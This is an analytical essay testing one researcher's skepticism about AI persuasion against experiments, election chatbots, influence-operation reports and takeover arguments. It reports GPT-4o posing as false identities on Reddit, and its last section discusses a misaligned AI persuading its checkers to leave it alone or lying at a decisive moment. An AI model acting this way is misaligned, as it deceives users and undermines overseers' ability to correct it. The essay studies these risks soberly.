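Stafford's separate claim that there is a limit on *what* AI can persuade people of depends on false claims being less persuasive than true ones. In these experiments, they were about equally persuasive. The difference between 0.89 and 0.75 is weak evidence by itself because it comes from only 13 data points, but the 2025 experiments also found no sign that false claims made a persuader less effective.

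The team could not establish why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add some weight to the case, or a persuader who makes many claims may be more likely to make one that matters to a particular listener. Either explanation would fit Stafford's view fairly well, because people would be responding to what the claims say. But as with the 2025 results, people may simply be impressed by the number of claims, in which case a long list of plausible but made-up claims would work just as well.

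Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz is a more direct test of the idea that reality limits persuasion, because its questions had correct answers. When Claude argued for wrong answers, it was more persuasive than the human persuaders, and people's accuracy fell. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea, at least within a single conversation.

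Having to stick to facts may not limit persuasion much either. There are usually enough facts to make a reasonable case for each side of a policy question, and the chatbots for Harris and Trump both persuaded people.

Stafford could reply that he is talking about a whole society over a long period, whereas these participants heard only one side, with nobody to contradict it. That seems right, but it changes the argument, because the limit on persuasion would then come less from each listener's reasoning than from the people and institutions that expose false claims. These experiments did not test how well those people and institutions do that.

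### Is AI persuasion "superhuman"?

Whether Stafford was right in 2025 to deny that language models have "superhuman" persuasive ability depends on what the word means.

Some writers apply terms like "superpersuasion" to any win over human experts. Clark (2026) put "Superpersuasion" in the title of *Import AI 462*, which covered these experiments, and Tadepalli calls the leading models superhuman "on paper". By that standard, Stafford's denial remained true for about six months, at least for typed conversations between strangers.

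Nobody has shown superpersuasion in the stronger sense of ability well beyond that of the best humans. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) places "genuinely superhuman" persuasion above a "peak human" level, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. The 2026 experiments included nobody at that level, and no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. World champion debaters are extremely good at a related skill, but they mostly practise winning formal debates rather than changing a stranger's mind in a chat window.

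Stafford seems to have meant a power to persuade that works differently from ordinary argument. The tie at human speed supports him, since it suggests that AI's individual messages were no more persuasive than a good debater's. But *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating* points out that the verdict depends on which comparison counts as fair. A political campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down, so in practice speed is part of the ability.

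Stafford expected AI's advantage of scale to come from the number of conversations it could hold. He had not predicted the 2026 experiments' finding that AI also has an advantage within a single conversation, because it can fit in much more information.

### What was left after five to ten months

The team contacted participants again in September 2026, three months after Stafford's commentary. In this follow-up, which was not preregistered, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans.

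People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much participants gave this time, and the effects of the two did not detectably differ.

These results bear out Stafford's 2025 suggestion that the effects might not last. His older worry was that people agree with a claim just because they have recently read it. That can hardly explain an effect still there months later, so AI does seem to have changed some people's minds. Recent reading might explain part of the 11 points that disappeared, but people may also have forgotten the arguments or heard better ones since.

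The follow-up also gives slight support to Stafford's optimism about reasoning. By then, 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect, although so little was left of either that the true shares could well be the same. Psychologists have found that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if AI had simply overwhelmed people with text before they could think, we might expect its effect to have faded faster than the humans' effect.

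## Whether persuasive AI endangers society

Language models that change minds in an experiment may still have little effect on society. Stafford doubts that they will disrupt public debate any more than social media already has. In his 2024 review, he also suggested that exaggerating the power of propaganda may itself do harm, by weakening people's faith in democracy and increasing support for censorship.

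### Whether people will listen

In June 2026 Stafford argued that people can choose whether to be open to persuasion. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, he wrote that the typical 14-minute conversation in the contest between AI and expert humans might involve much more sincere engagement than most people give to other points of view in daily life. If persuasive text appears everywhere, he expects people's "native scepticism" to protect them from being swayed in every direction.

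Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes a similar argument. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting somebody's attention is harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, against $100 with traditional campaign methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which campaigns still have to pay when they use AI.

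Some campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 used chatbots that text voters and answer their replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but adopted the chatbots so that voters would feel listened to. Few voters seem to have wanted to talk. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the people it texted replied to the chatbot, and only 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, roughly AI's effect in the 2026 contest, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would have been about 0.2 points. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports an even lower rate, with 73 of 8,000 people willing to discuss politics with an AI.

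Tadepalli also looked for an effect on election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans did about 90% of the spending. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is decent evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and a four-point error could easily hide a shift of half a point. Most of the money also went on advertisements, whereas the experiments that worry people tested conversations.

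But the argument from attention applies only to persuaders who have to find an audience, and chatbots already have one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. Somebody who asks a chatbot to explain a tax proposal has already chosen to listen. A campaign can't easily exploit this, but the company that runs the chatbot could.

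People's natural scepticism may also work less well against a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's starting position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

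Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many said it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. This is awkward for Stafford, who favours a theory of reasoning in which people reason best when they argue with each other. If they don't argue with a chatbot, they lose some of the protection that arguing gives them.

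The evidence is limited. Few people care much about when they exercise, and they might argue harder about abortion or immigration. Tomaino randomly assigned what people believed about their partner, so that belief did cause the difference in persuasion, but it is less certain that it did so by changing how much people argued back. People may simply have trusted an AI to be neutral. The finding concerns people who are already in a conversation, so it doesn't affect Stafford's point about starting one. It does weaken the hope that people will dismiss arguments they know to be AI-generated. The 2026 contest team calls the evidence for such a defence weak, since earlier research had not found that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive.

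### Whether models that lie will lose trust

Stafford answers the fear of a "manipulation machine" by imagining the same fear about books. Books persuade people because they contain facts and arguments, so someone might worry that a book full of lies could persuade anyone of anything. But people have been able to write such books for thousands of years without gaining that power. Stafford thinks participants in the experiments gave the models the benefit of the doubt, and that models which "start pushing out lies" will lose it, along with their power to persuade.

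Stafford takes the pessimistic alternative seriously. Each political side might gather facts for its own models, invent more when it runs out, and then try to take over the institutions that produce facts so that the ones it prefers get into the models. He finds this worryingly close to what already happens without AI. But he writes that "some corruption isn't complete corruption", and he expects facts to keep some of their value.

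Listeners seem poor at catching false claims. In the 2026 contest, the team compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly the listener felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

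This does not refute Stafford, because his claim is about reputation, which a single conversation can't test. A persuader loses trust only when someone learns that a claim was false, connects it with its source, and treats that source differently next time. Participants in the contest judged their partner as soon as the conversation ended, so they had no time to lose trust in it. A proper test would let people use the same chatbot for months, expose some of its false claims during that time, and then measure whether it persuaded them less than an honest chatbot did.

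The result shows that the correction would have to come from outside the conversation. This is easier with books than with chatbots, because every reader of a book gets the same text, so one critic can find a lie and warn everybody. A chatbot writes something different for each person, in private, and a false claim may never reach anyone who knows better. Researchers and journalists can still test a well-known model and publish its error rate, which would damage the company behind it. Stafford's expectation is therefore most plausible for named products with a reputation to lose, and least plausible for covert accounts, whose owners can delete them and open new ones.

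A persuader can also mislead people with carefully selected true facts, which leave critics no false statement to expose. A model that knows a great deal has many facts to select from. The 2026 team concludes that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on whoever builds and deploys the models. They call it an open question whether safeguards can keep up.

### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

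Stafford also argues that people persuaded by a model are likely to encounter opposing persuasion, especially during an election, and that whatever led them to their original view will probably influence them again. The fading of AI's effect in the 2026 follow-up is consistent with this, but ordinary forgetting would explain it just as well.

Two persuaders cancel out only if they reach the same people and are about equally effective. In the 2024 US experiment, both sides used the same technology, but the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters more than twice as far as the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters. Outside elections there may be no opposing persuader at all, as when a swindler persuades a pensioner to send money.

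The 2026 contest team worries more broadly that persuasive AI could concentrate power. They say influence could go to those who can best get and use the strongest systems, such as large companies, political campaigns and states. Or, if everybody has the same access, it could go to the companies that build the systems, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

The first danger looks limited for now. As Tadepalli points out, every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use persuasive AI, though richer ones can pay to reach more people. The second is harder to answer with Stafford's argument. If both candidates rent the same model, and the supplier has trained it to argue better for one of them, more competition between the campaigns will not correct the bias. Voters who ask the model for neutral advice may get the same bias. Competition between suppliers would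 help, as would outside tests that compare how well a model argues for each side. Stafford comes closest to this problem when he imagines outside partisans getting the "right" facts into language models, but he doesn't discuss a supplier that biases its own model.

The same team also sees ways AI could spread power more widely. Cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with rivals who can afford professionals. It might also leave citizens better informed, which Stafford also hopes for, but that depends on what it replaces. Much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so an imperfect chatbot could still be an improvement. In the contest, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the choice of model would matter a lot.

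### False identities and real influence campaigns

In 2024 Stafford bet that the main harm from AI text generation would come from "false identities, communities and narratives" rather than from persuasive text. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which lets us check this against two real campaigns.

The first was Russian and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that its operators ran a supposed research organisation called the Social Research Center. They recruited people in Latin America who apparently did honest research without knowing who they were working for, and who seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to help produce other material, including fake leaked documents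 and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), however, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors.

The second campaign was Iranian. Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the US and Iran to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

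Stafford's forecast is fairly accurate here. The false identities he named got the material into places where people would read it, but he also named false communities, and the mass-produced comments from invented people achieved little. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, of the campaigns the operators mentioned, those that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI was struck by how closely both operations resembled those of "the pre-AI age", which is good support for Stafford's view that AI continues the history of human persuasion.

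Such campaigns may still do harm. Tadepalli calls them "hilariously" ineffective and points to OpenAI's first report, in which none of five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far an operation spreads. But Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. So at least one campaign with some AI help has spread widely, though nobody knows how many readers believed its claims. OpenAI can also report only on operators it caught using its models.

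False identities may matter in conversation as well. Linch, a writer for the AI research organisation Forethought, describes a covert study in which researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Its accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In an OpenAI test, contractors who rated GPT-4o's written arguments on similar topics had put it at about the 78th percentile.

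Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate what models can do. The comparison can't show how much the false identities contributed, because one test measured changed minds and the other measured the opinions of paid raters. Still, listeners are supposed to check who is speaking and why, and an account that poses as a rape victim defeats that check. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Stafford's good news is about persuasion in this sense. The Reddit accounts did both at once, and we can learn little about that combination from the experiments Stafford reviewed in 2025 and 2026.

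### Could persuasion help an AI take control?

The discussion so far has been about people using AI to persuade other people. AI safety researchers also worry about a *misaligned* AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Even if such a system could do little by itself at first, it could persuade people to act for it, or talk the staff who check its behaviour into leaving it alone.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that present systems' persuasive ability is within the human range, but that they could go well past the best humans and are reasonably likely to do so in the near future. Linch thinks that ability would be important in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. It could be catastrophic even without a takeover, in Linch's view, because people might come to believe false things just when they need good judgement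 about AI, or become attached to preferences they would have rejected on reflection.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. In October 2026 Linch put AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's. In December he kept that estimate for the real world but put AI higher in laboratory tests, between professionals and the very best humans. One reason for the lower real-world estimate is that industries which depend on persuasion seem to have adopted language models no faster than other office work. Software engineers adopted them much faster, and one would expect salespeople and marketers to do the same if the models were already as persuasive as professionals.

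The second step has the least evidence, since no experiment has shown AI to be far more persuasive than the best humans. AI's lead in the 2026 contest depended on long, fast messages, which may help less in a relationship that lasts for months than in a 14-minute chat. But Linch argues that experiments probably don't show the tested models' full ability, and researchers can't ethically try the most manipulative methods. In a note on the December article, he has since said that new evidence of AI speeding up AI research makes him think superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

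Stafford's published arguments address only part of this case. His denial that there are "Words of Power" is a good answer to anyone who imagines an AI hypnotising its victims, but Linch describes a superhuman persuader that would need no trick to bypass human thought. It would simply be substantially better than the best human politicians and diplomats. Linch also counts changing what people expect others to do as persuasion. For example, someone who convinces each general that all the others support a coup may bring the coup about, even though every general responds sensibly to what he believes.

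Stafford's reasons for calm about the public also apply poorly to a small group of people who work with an AI every day. They already give it far more than 14 minutes of their attention. The AI could be honest with them for a year and then lie once, when the lie mattered most, and they might stop trusting it too late. If they used copies of the same model to check its advice, they might not get a real second opinion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* addresses objections very like Stafford's, including that people are stubborn and that somebody will catch the lies, and concludes that they are mostly wrong.

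Stafford's December 2025 review and the passages Techdirt quotes from June 2026 don't discuss an AI with aims of its own, so neither should be read as a view on AI takeover. But his 2024 objection that agreeing in a survey is not the same as making a sacrifice is relevant to takeover. Helping an AI escape human control would require about as great a sacrifice as any action could, and the most that any experiment he reviewed has shown AI persuading people to give up is part of a £1 bonus.
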